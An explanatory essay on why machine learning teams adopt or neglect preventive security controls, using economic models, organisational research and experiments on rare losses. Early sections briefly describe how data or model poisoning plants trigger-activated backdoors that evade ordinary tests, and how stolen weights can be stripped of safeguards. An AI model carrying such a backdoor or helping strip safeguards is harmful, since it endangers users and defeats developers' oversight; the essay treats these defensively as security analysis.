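# Why machine learning teams adopt or neglect security controls that pay off only when an attack comes

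## The controls, and why their benefit is hard to see

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Teams that build machine learning systems can choose among many controls, from permissions on stored models to staged attacks on their own products. Most are preventive controls, whose benefit is that an incident (a security failure that leads to harm or unauthorised access) does not happen. They take working time and money and slow releases right away, but they benefit the team only if an attacker later turns up.

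Teams may neglect these controls because the benefit is late and invisible, but teams also neglect controls that they have never heard of or that are nobody's job. The reason matters because training helps a team that does not know about a control but does little for one that has decided to wait.

### From data to a working model

A machine learning pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a working model. A team collects and cleans data, then trains a model on it by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the outputs fit the examples. The team stores the weights with records of the data and code used to produce them, then deploys the model so that customers or other software can query it. Many teams skip part of this and download a trained model from a registry, a public site for sharing software packages or models.

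People in several roles work on these steps. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on pipelines, describes a scheme by Zhang and Jaskolka that gives separate security duties to business leads, data engineers, data scientists, the engineers who run the software infrastructure and the engineers who automate the path from training to release. Security staff may be a separate group. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Depending on the organisation's size, these were people on different teams, people on the same team, or a single person. So the person whose work a control slows down may well not be the person held responsible for an incident.

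*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. During training, an attacker who controls part of the data can insert or alter examples (data poisoning), and one who controls the model can change its weights directly (model poisoning). Either method can plant a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, such as a square of white pixels in a picture. After deployment, an attacker can alter an input so that the model misreads it (evasion), as when a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An attacker can also send queries and work out details of the model from the answers (model extraction). These attacks and the defences against them are called adversarial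 machine learning. Attackers can also steal the model itself, since its weights are files and a stolen password may be enough to copy them.

### Three controls and who pays for them

Model access control limits who can read, change, copy or query a model and its weights. It also helps protect training data. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's X-Force team showing that an attacker with valid credentials for widely used commercial platforms could poison this data as well as steal models.

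The main drawback of access control is inconvenience. A researcher has to ask for permission, wait for it, and work in an environment that restricts copying. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) lists system performance and staff morale among the things a control can affect, and neither is a direct expense. Hardware protection can also reduce speed. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a sealed device that would hold a model's weights and do all the computing with them, and suggest keeping the performance loss below 10%.

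The developer pays for these controls, but part of the benefit goes to other people. Gekker and colleagues point out that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards using relatively few training examples, then distribute the altered copy. The people whom that copy would harm have no say in the developer's security budget and can't see the protection they receive. The security engineer can see refused requests in a log, but a refused request may be a colleague's mistake, and the log rarely shows what would have happened if it had been allowed.

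Defences against data poisoning are meant to keep tampered examples out of the training data, or to limit the damage when some get in. Teams record where data came from, search it for anomalies, and keep earlier versions of data and models so they can revert to them. Data engineers and data scientists do most of this work. A strict filter also discards good examples, which can make the model perform worse, and the product team then has to deal with the drop in performance. The benefit may come months after training, when an attacker would have used a backdoor, and much of it goes to the model's users.

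A team may not notice when a poisoning attack succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a planted trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would degrade the model and raise suspicion. A poisoned model can therefore do well on ordinary tests. If a year passes with no sign of an attack, it may be that nobody attacked, that the defence worked, or that an attack succeeded unnoticed. The defences also come without guarantees. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers adopt many of them because they appear to work in practice, and new attack techniques may defeat them. A data scientist who adopts such a defence may therefore give up some accuracy without knowing whether it will stop an attack.

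Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses before others do. The company pays for specialists, and then for the engineering time to make repairs. Gekker and colleagues describe commercial red-teaming as "often expensive". But unlike most security measures, it gives managers a list of weaknesses they can read, even if no attacker has appeared yet. Access control and poisoning defences produce nothing comparable when there is no attack.

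This makes red-teaming the easiest of the three controls to justify in a budget meeting. But only the findings are visible; the benefit of fixing them, as with the other controls, is an attack that does not succeed. A staged attack also shows only that something is possible, not how often anyone will try it. And when a red team finds nothing, the reason may be a strong system or a weak team. Gekker and colleagues hold that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no means of enforcing repairs, and that the exercise can then create a false sense of security. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, so their view that firms should buy more and better exercises needs independent support.

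### What five quiet years can prove

A team can learn little about a control's benefit from its own record. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a team has a 5% chance of an incident each year without a certain control and a 1% chance with it. The control removes four fifths of the risk, but the team will probably see no incident over five years either way. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77%, without the control and 0.99⁵, or 95%, with it.

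Most teams in both groups have no incident in five years. A clean five-year record is only about 1.2 times as likely with the control as without it (95% versus 77%). A manager who has bought the control might start with even odds that it works, in which case her yearly risk is 1%, or that it doesn't, in which case the risk is 5%. After five clean years, she should put the chance that it works at about 55%. She would need about 56 clean years to reach odds of ten to one. An incident is five times as likely at the higher risk, so a single one would cancel the evidence from 39 clean years. After five years, 77% of the managers who didn't buy the control have saved the money and had no incident.

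Pooling many teams helps, but not cheaply. A trial comparing the two groups, with the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 280

team-years in each group. That is 56 teams on each side for five years, if one treats every year as independent, and the result would rest on about 14 incidents against 3. If teams notice only half of their incidents, which is quite conceivable for poisoning, the requirement roughly doubles to about 580.

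Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that watching a system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given security measure is necessary. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not disprove the advice against such passwords, and nothing else could either. New attacks can add measures to the list of recommendations, but experience never removes any, and the list provides no sound way to rank them.

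Herley's result reflects as badly on security experts as on the clients who neglect their advice. If experts can never turn out to be wrong in recommending a measure, a busy team has some reason to discount their recommendations, and leaving a control unused is not necessarily a mistake. However, the result depends on leaving the time period open. A trial could refute the claim that a control cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, because that claim covers a fixed period, but the obstacle is that the trial would be expensive.

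Organisations do not usually reason in likelihood ratios anyway. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), which discusses how to value the work of teams that track attackers, uses the term "prevention paradox" for a measurement problem. Such a team's greatest success is preventing incidents, which is largely invisible because the only sign of it is that nothing bad happens. Security then often looks like a pure cost. Decision-makers make this worse by giving more weight to recent and visible events than to future risks, and after several quiet quarters they come to regard quiet as normal. The paper proposes estimating the value of prevention indirectly, from red-team exercises, scenarios and reviews of near misses (events that could have become incidents but by chance did not). Each of these methods relies on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

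The same problem occurs outside computing. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a paper on preventing addiction, Rogers (2002) argued that new practices requiring action now to avoid an unwanted condition later spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms, flood insurance and low-salt diets as examples. The theory also holds that new practices spread faster when their results are easier to observe.

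*Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) provides some evidence to the contrary. The researchers expected solar power's preventive quality to make Finnish households less willing to sign up for it. In their survey of 284 people, it was instead the strongest positive contributor to the intention to adopt. This is limited evidence about security controls, because respondents found the questionnaire on an electricity company's website, they reported intentions rather than purchases, and one of the two schemes paid a visible credit on the monthly bill. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people dislike prevention as such.

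### Knowing, adopting and using

A team can know of a control without adopting it, or adopt it without using it effectively. Any of the three controls could be adopted only on paper, appearing in a policy or an audit file but having no practical effect. For example, a policy might restrict the weights to four named people while an old shared password still opens the folder. A scanner might flag odd training examples while nobody reads the alerts, or a red team might report weaknesses that nobody fixes.

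Theories of how practices spread also separate these steps. *Planned Behavior Change*, a University of Florida guide to Rogers's model, lists the decision to adopt, then implementation, then confirmation, when the adopter decides whether to continue. It also includes an initial stage of no knowledge, which later researchers added. A control that a team adopts after a scare can lapse at the confirmation stage if three years pass without an attack. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen cite research that found prevention harder to sustain when people must repeat the behaviour. That applies more to access rules, which people must follow every day, than to a red-team exercise, which a company can buy once.

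Readers will misread survey figures if they confuse knowing about a control with adopting it or using it effectively. If 80% of teams know about a control, half of those have adopted it, and half of the adopters use it effectively, a survey could accurately report 80%, 40% or 20% depending on the question, but only the 20% would have the protection.

### Candidate explanations of neglect

Researchers and practitioners offer several explanations for why teams go without a control, and more than one may apply to the same team.

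- Ignorance. The team does not know that the attack exists, or does not know that a defence does.

- Reasoned waiting. The team knows and has decided that the control is not worth its cost yet. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) gives the textbook rule, which is to invest if the control costs less than the risk it eliminates, and adds that the impact of an avoided event is difficult to measure. A team might also hold off because today's defence may not survive next year's attacks.

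- Misjudged rare risks. The team tries to weigh cost against risk but gets the risk wrong. A long quiet spell makes an attack feel less likely than it is, and a breach in the news can have the opposite effect.

- Incentives and unassigned responsibility. Those who would pay for the control are not those who would benefit, or nobody has the task. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) has a neat example: a computer owner might spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying her own disk, but hardly to stop her machine from taking part in an attack on Amazon. Buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software also have no reason to pay more for it. At the level of the firm, *A Research Ecosystem for Secure Computing* (2021) observes that profit-oriented companies count their own losses from a breach and routinely ignore everyone else's. Responsibility can also slip between a team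 and its supplier, when each expects the other to have dealt with security.

- Difficulty of use. The team wants the control and cannot make it work with the people and tools it has. Gekker and colleagues name distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as barriers that hold up adoption even where a fix exists. Defaults matter here too, a default being what a tool does unless the user changes it, because a protection that is already switched on asks for no effort.

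Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". The analyst may not have followed the field, may have sensibly put other threats first, or may have underrated a danger that had not yet reached the firm.

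## What economic and organisational models predict

Reasoned waiting is the easiest explanation for neglect to model mathematically, because it assumes only that a team compares the cost of a control with the losses it would prevent. Economists have used such models to work out when a firm should buy protection, when it should wait, and when it will buy less than everyone else would like. Management researchers have instead modelled teams that want to do preventive work but end up dropping it.

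### How much a firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that is deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the chance that an attack would succeed if the firm spends nothing more, and S(z, v) the chance after it spends z. L is the chance that somebody attacks multiplied by the damage a breach would do. The firm chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

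(v − S(z, v))L − z

It should keep spending for as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly money reduces the risk. In a simple case that Gordon and Loeb examine, S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective the spending is. If a = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and halving it again takes another $200,000. The net benefit is then vL − vL/(az + 1) − z. Its slope with respect to z is avL/(az + 1)² − 1, which equals zero when

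z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is below 1, the slope is negative from the start and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose L is $4 million, which could mean a 40% chance of an attack that would do $10 million of damage.

| Chance that an attack succeeds (v) | Best spending | Chance after spending | Net expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | 2% | $0 |
| 4% | $26,500 | 3.2% | $7,000 |
| 50% | $347,000 | 11% | $1,206,000 |

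If the chance of a loss is 2%, the firm's expected loss is $80,000, but it is still right to spend nothing on security because the first dollar would reduce that figure by only 80 cents. Spending starts to pay at 2.5%. Just above that point, neglect is a mistake but costs little. Skipping the control costs the firm about $7,000 at 4% and $1.2 million at 50%.

These amounts depend on what the firm believes about v, and a single incident can change that belief greatly. Suppose a team thinks its system has a 98% chance of being strong, in which case 1% of attacks would succeed, and a 2% chance of being weak, in which case half would. Its estimate of v is just under 2%, and the team spends nothing. If an attack then succeeds, the team should put the chance that its system is weak at about 50%, because attacks succeed much more often against weak systems. Its estimate of v rises to about 26% and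 its best spending to about $221,000, although the system has not changed. So a burst of spending after a breach does not prove that the team was careless beforehand.

Quiet years do not have the opposite effect, because v is the chance that an attack succeeds, and a year without attacks provides no evidence about it. News of an attack on another company can also raise spending, because it raises the estimated chance of being attacked and therefore L.

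The team also has to guess a. If a is half as large, the firm at 4% should also spend nothing. This matters for defences against data poisoning, because a data scientist will leave one out if they doubt either that it works or that anyone will attack, and an outside observer can't tell from the decision which doubt led to it.

Gordon and Loeb use a one-period model, in which the firm pays and benefits at the same moment. Adding a delay changes the results little. If the loss would come a year later and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the vulnerability (v) above which spending is worthwhile rises from 2.5% to 2.75%, and the best spending at v = 50% falls from $347,000 to $326,000. A year's delay would therefore not make a firm with ordinary discount rates abandon a clearly worthwhile control. Delay could explain widespread neglect only if the people deciding were much more impatient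 than that, or expected to be in another job when the attack came.

Invisibility could be a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that the firm knows its risks. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. In laboratory studies, people who learn about rare losses from experience also tend to give them too little weight.

### The 37% limit and its exceptions

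Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two kinds of breach function, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. One of the two is a slightly more general form of the function above. In the worked example, the best spending peaks at 25% of the expected loss, when v is 10%. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 1/e limit holds for every breach function that meets their basic assumptions.

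The Gordon-Loeb limit on security spending, about 37% of the expected loss, does not hold for every control. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case in which the best spending reaches 50% of the expected loss, and others in which it approaches 100% under slightly looser assumptions. This can happen when each additional dollar spent reduces the expected loss by the same amount. Suppose a firm keeps copies of a model in 90 places, and securing each one costs $1,000 and removes an equal share of a $100,000 expected loss. Every $1,000 saves about $1,111, so the firm should secure all 90 places and spend 90% of the expected loss.

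Gordon and Loeb point out that the limit also fails when there are fixed costs. Suppose the firm in the earlier example must pay $100,000 to set up an access system before any further spending has an effect. It should then spend nothing until v reaches 10%, rather than 2.5%, and at that point spend $200,000 in total, which is half the expected loss. Large set-up costs therefore widen the range of v in which a firm reasonably spends nothing, and make its first purchase larger.

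The basic model also assumes that attacks arrive with a fixed probability whatever the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, and finds that the defender's best spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. A manager who caps spending at 37% could therefore be underspending by a wide margin.

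However, more risk does not always justify more spending. In Gordon and Loeb's other breach function, S = v^(az+1), very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. With a as before and L at $400,000, the firm should spend only if v is between about 10% and 70%. An incident that convinces a team that nearly every attack will succeed could therefore end its spending. A team that trains models on text from the open web might reason this way about data poisoning.

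### When waiting pays

A firm that declines a security investment today can still make it next year. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, applied real options theory to this choice. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and it is valuable when the firm expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control costs $100,000 and the firm plans over five years. There is a 40% chance that attackers are interested in the firm, in which case it would lose $60,000 a year without the control, and a 60% chance that it would lose nothing. Buying now has an expected gain of 0.4 × $300,000 − $100,000 = $20,000, so under the usual cost-benefit rule the firm should buy. But waiting a year and buying only if attackers turn up has an expected gain of 0.4 × ($240,000 − $100,000) = $56,000.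 Waiting exposes the firm to one year's losses but avoids a 60% chance of wasting $100,000.

*Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to cover when to invest as well as how much.

Firms may also wait because they do not know which weakness attackers will use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of how hard each attack is. In every round, the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker then uses the cheapest remaining way in, if it is profitable, and the defender can block it in the next round. In the paper's example, fraud in shops fell after British banks replaced payment card signatures with PINs, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without a physical card rose sharply. Criminals moved to these other kinds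 of fraud faster than the banks had foreseen.

Böhme and Moore calculate the best strategy for 25 possible threats:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the firm can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

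At an uncertainty of 1, a firm that can add defences later starts with fewer than a firm that must commit at the outset, and it suffers more attacks. It still earns a higher return on its security spending, 52.8% against 31.2%, because it buys fewer defences that it turns out not to need. At higher uncertainty, the firm that can add defences later has reason to start with seven, while the firm that must commit at the outset buys none. Böhme and Moore also find that costs the firm cannot recover raise early spending when uncertainty is moderate.

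Red-teaming can find weaknesses before criminals do. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to security engineering before a product's release, which it treats as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and make attacks more expensive. In Böhme and Moore's results, reducing uncertainty from 4 to 1 cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%, although the firm has to buy two more defences at the start. A red team that finds real weaknesses might have a similar effect, but only if the firm also pays for the repairs.

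*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the boldest case for waiting. Its model lets the attacker know all the defences and behave in any way. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and money spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After each attack, the defender shifts some of the budget towards the route the attacker used, taking account of all earlier attacks so as not to overreact to the latest. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence designed with complete knowledge of the system. The reactive defender can do better than a planner who guesses wrongly what attackers want, because it spends nothing on routes that nobody attacks.

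The guarantee depends on there being many attacks. If there are 100 routes and each dollar of defence costs the attacker a dollar, Barth and colleagues' formula limits the attacker's extra profit per attack to about the defender's entire budget after ten attacks, a fifth of it after 100 and a twentieth after 1,000. These are worst-case limits, but the guarantee is of little use to a team that expects one serious attack in a decade. The defender also starts with no defences, because it has not yet seen any routes, so the first attack costs the attacker nothing.

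### Stolen weights and the limits of waiting

All of these arguments hold only if the firm can survive its first loss and learn from it. In Böhme and Moore's calculations, an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender observes attacks and can reallocate its budget without penalty. They call reactive security ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to apply what it learned.

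These assumptions fit stolen model weights badly, because a company can change its passwords after a theft but cannot recall the stolen weights. In the earlier example of the firm with the $100,000 control, if interested attackers would steal its weights in the first year and do all $300,000 of damage at once, buying the control now still has an expected gain of $20,000. Waiting no longer has any value, because the attackers reveal themselves only after the damage is done.

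A firm may not learn much from the theft of its model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a team with poor logs may never find out. The security budget is also not entirely flexible. A security engineer can change tasks within a week, but a company can't set up secure hardware for its weights at short notice after an alarm.

Not every model needs expensive protection from the first day. Weights lose commercial value as better models appear, and a company that trains a new model every few months gets another chance to protect its weights with the next one. Delaying protection may be sensible for a small model that a rival could easily train itself. Delay is much harder to justify for a model that outsiders could use to do serious harm, because the harm can continue after the company has replaced the model.

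Reactive security is better suited to attacks through a model's public interface. These attacks can be frequent, but each may do little damage, and they leave records of the queries. Data poisoning is an intermediate case. A company can often survive it by withdrawing the poisoned model and retraining it, but it has to notice the poisoning first. A team could therefore have good reason to wait for an attack before adopting some controls, but not others.

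### Losses that fall on others

So far the firm has counted only its own losses. Suppose that in the first example a breach would also cost outsiders three times as much as the firm, making the total L $16 million. At v = 2%, the firm should still spend nothing if it counts only its own losses, but about $79,000 if it counts everyone's. Better information about the risk would not close this gap, because the firm has already correctly calculated what to spend given its own losses. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, includes a modified Gordon-Loeb model that deals with this kind of underinvestment.

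A company's safety may also depend on what others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models companies that can each be harmed through another's weakness, as when an airline accepts a transferred bag that a less careful airline failed to inspect. Suppose two companies share access to a model, and a breach would cost each of them $1 million. Without a control, a company has a 10% chance of a breach through its own systems. If its partner has no control, there is also a 20% chance of a breach through the partner. The control costs $90,000 and stops only breaches through the company's own systems.

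If the partner has the control, a company should buy it too, because it costs $90,000 and removes $100,000 of expected loss. If the partner doesn't have it, buying it removes only $80,000 of expected loss, less than its price, because the partner's weakness might cause the loss anyway. Since each company should do what the other does, both could end up buying the control for $90,000 each, or both could go without it and face expected losses of $280,000 each, which neither could improve on by buying it alone.

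*Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags and Johnson, 2009) likewise starts from the observation that one participant's failure often harms the security of others. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) sets out to model why investment in security varies greatly among internet users, even though most know that it is important and can easily get the tools. The two stable outcomes might also help to explain this variation. Companies with identical risks and knowledge could behave quite differently simply because their partners do.

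### Work that nobody measures

Even when a control would benefit the firm itself, the people who have to operate it may have other incentives. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and the chief information security officer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model for such conflicts. In it, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure the results of some much better than others. If the employer pays for measurable results, the employee moves effort away from her other tasks.

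Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her manager asks for 32 hours on new features and eight on checking training data, and she agrees. The company then introduces a bonus for features. Every hour of checking now costs her money, so she has a reason to spend all 40 hours on features. The company values the checking, but it cannot pay for attacks that did not happen, and a larger bonus for features would give her more reason to neglect the checking. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cares about both tasks may do best to offer no bonus.

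Economic models also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the work that is hard to measure. A separate security team is one version of this. Engineers are not tempted to skip checks that the security team does, but the division does not help much with controls that need the engineers' cooperation, such as asking for permission to open the model weights. Red-teaming has a related problem because its findings are easy to count. A company that rewards the number of findings may get many trivial ones, and the engineers who have to fix them still gain nothing by doing so.

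### The capability trap

Pay is only one source of pressure. Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied more than a dozen organisations, in industries from semiconductors to oil. Their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explains how well-meaning managers and workers can gradually abandon preventive work.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, or how much it gets done per hour. Improvement work builds capability, which declines without maintenance. When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to work longer (the Work Harder loop), which raises output at once and closes the gap. Or they can invest in better methods (the Work Smarter loop). This raises the output of every later hour, but the results take months in a simple process and can take several years in a complex one such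 as product development.

When people cannot work longer hours, they make time by cutting training, maintenance and documentation. This is the Shortcuts loop, and it works at first because capability does not fall straight away. A machine learning team that stops recording where its data came from will probably release its next model sooner and notice no harm.

Capability then starts to decline. The gap between output and target opens again, pressure increases, and people have even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the Reinvestment loop. The loop can also build capability, when better methods free up time that the team puts into further improvement, but in most of the organisations they studied it reduced capability. They call the result the capability trap. The machine learning team might discover that it is in this trap when someone finds suspicious examples and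 nobody can say which models used them.

Managers tend to mistake output gained by dropping improvement work for the result of extra effort. Suppose they demand six more hours of productive work a week from each person. People find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that their staff had been slacking, which overstates the effect of extra effort threefold. When output later falls, they apply more pressure. The organisation also promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

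The trap differs from reasoned waiting because the team would be better off if it did the preventive work. Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the leading chemical companies, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Its staff developed a game in which players saw costs rise before they fell. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 a year to 131. Members of one team there had known for eight years how to fix a butane leak to the flare. The repair took them two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

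These results are striking, but nobody assigned the plants to the programme at random, and keener managers may have joined first. The Lima figures also come largely from people involved in the work. A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can see within months whether maintenance helps, whereas a security team may see its costs rise without seeing any benefit, so it would find it harder to escape the trap. It has a better chance where the control also makes daily work easier. For example, good records of training data help engineers trace ordinary errors as well as poisoning.

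Rogers argues that preventive practices spread slowly through a population of possible adopters. His general theory holds that a new practice spreads sooner if it has visible results and a clear advantage over what people do now, fits their habits, is simple, and can be tried out first. If this is right, red-teaming should spread faster than defences against data poisoning, because a company can try a single red-teaming exercise, while a month's trial of a poisoning defence will rarely show whether it works.

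Slow adoption would not by itself prove Rogers right, because it would also occur if most teams were still below the point at which spending becomes worthwhile in Gordon and Loeb's model. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what the teams believed about their risks and whether those beliefs were reasonable.

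## What experiments show about rare losses and security work

Economic models can show when a firm would be right to go without a control, but they take the firm's estimate of the risk as given. To study how people form such estimates, psychologists have offered them choices between a small certain loss and a rare large one. Security researchers have run experiments in which managers invest in defenses against simulated attacks, and others in which programmers decide whether to protect users' passwords.

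### Reading the odds and learning them

A security engineer may know about a risk from reports of attacks on other companies, while a developer in the same firm knows only that nothing has gone wrong so far. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this difference in how people learn about a risk affects their choices in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Israel pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The others saw a button for each gamble, and each click showed them one outcome drawn from it. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

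| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
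| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third choice most closely resembles buying a security control. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most who learned the odds by clicking chose the gamble.

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the gap in the second row was small enough to be explained by chance. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its odds implied, whether it was good or bad, while those who read the odds chose as if it mattered more. Sampling therefore made students more cautious in the fourth row, where the rare event is a 20% chance of losing nothing, and they were more willing to accept the certain loss.

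Both the stakes and the students' mistakes were tiny. Choosing the gamble in the third row gave up 0.2 points on average, less than half a cent. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh rare events when the options are worth nearly the same, but it does not show that a team that had seen few attacks would turn down a control costing a tenth of the loss it prevented.

Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons for the gap. The first is that people took small samples. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the third row, where the rare event was a 32-point loss, this happened to 12 students, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, six took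 it.

The second reason is that recent outcomes counted for more. The researchers split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. Average payoffs in the later half correctly predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so it can have little influence even on someone who has seen it. A team that suffered a breach eight years ago might behave much like one that never had one. The same tendency would make a team overreact in the month after an incident.

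### The dispute over sampling error

Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains why people appear to underweight rare events, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Small samples usually contain too few rare events, so someone who never saw a loss can seem to underweight it despite judging her own sample correctly. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

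In the third choice, sampling error probably explains most of the gap. Of the 13 students who saw the loss at least as often as expected, 46% gambled, which is much closer to the 36% of those who read the odds than to the 72% of all who sampled. But the group was small, and some of them had seen the loss more often than its odds implied, which should have made them more cautious.

Missing information is not a good explanation for repeated choices. When people read that they can either lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend at first to accept the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds in which they see the results, they come to prefer the gamble, even though they knew the odds from the start.

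The dispute affects how best to change a team's behaviour. If teams neglect controls only because their own records are short, sharing incident data between companies should help a great deal. If people gradually come to weigh their own experience more heavily than odds they already know, a yearly briefing on attacks could lose its effect over the quiet months that follow, and the team would need reminders.

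### Frequent checks and near misses

These findings also bear on how a company should enforce a security rule. A company that wants engineers to stop copying model weights to their own machines could catch 1% of violations and impose a $1,000 penalty, or catch half of them and impose a nuisance equivalent to losing $20, such as having to explain the copy to a colleague. The average penalty is $10 per violation under either policy. But after seven violations, an engineer has a 93% chance of never having been penalized under the first policy and less than a 1% chance under the second.

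If engineers learn from experience as the students did, the frequent mild penalty should change their behaviour more than the severe one. The severe one might work better on new staff, who have only read about it. This is an inference from gambles to workplace rules. Frequent enforcement is easier for some controls, such as access rules, because software can check every attempt to copy a file. Checking often whether someone has reviewed training data carefully would take up a supervisor's time, because it requires judgement.

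Near misses could give a team a larger sample to learn from. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of getting into a team's system each year, but only one intrusion in ten does any harm. The team's yearly risk of a harmful incident is then 5%, so, as in the first section's example, it will probably go five years without one. But it has a 97% chance of at least one intrusion in that time. A team that records intrusions would soon learn that its defences are weak, while one that counts only losses would see a year with a harmless intrusion as another good year, and might take it as evidence that its defences had held.

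### Investing against simulated attacks

Security investments also take time to work, a difficulty for managers that the gambles leave out. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, which supplied the textbook investment rule in the first section, mainly reports on a simulation game about this problem. Each player runs an imaginary company for five years and tries to earn as much total profit as possible. Every year, the player decides how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, up to 5% for each. The spending lowers profit immediately, but the protection builds up gradually. Attacks reduce profit until the company finds and repairs the affected systems.

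*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* compares 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with 29 master's students who had none. Everyone played a game in two ten-minute rounds, first against five attacks with fixed times and sizes, then against five with random times and sizes. They could restart the game as often as they liked, and the researchers analysed 1,479 complete runs.

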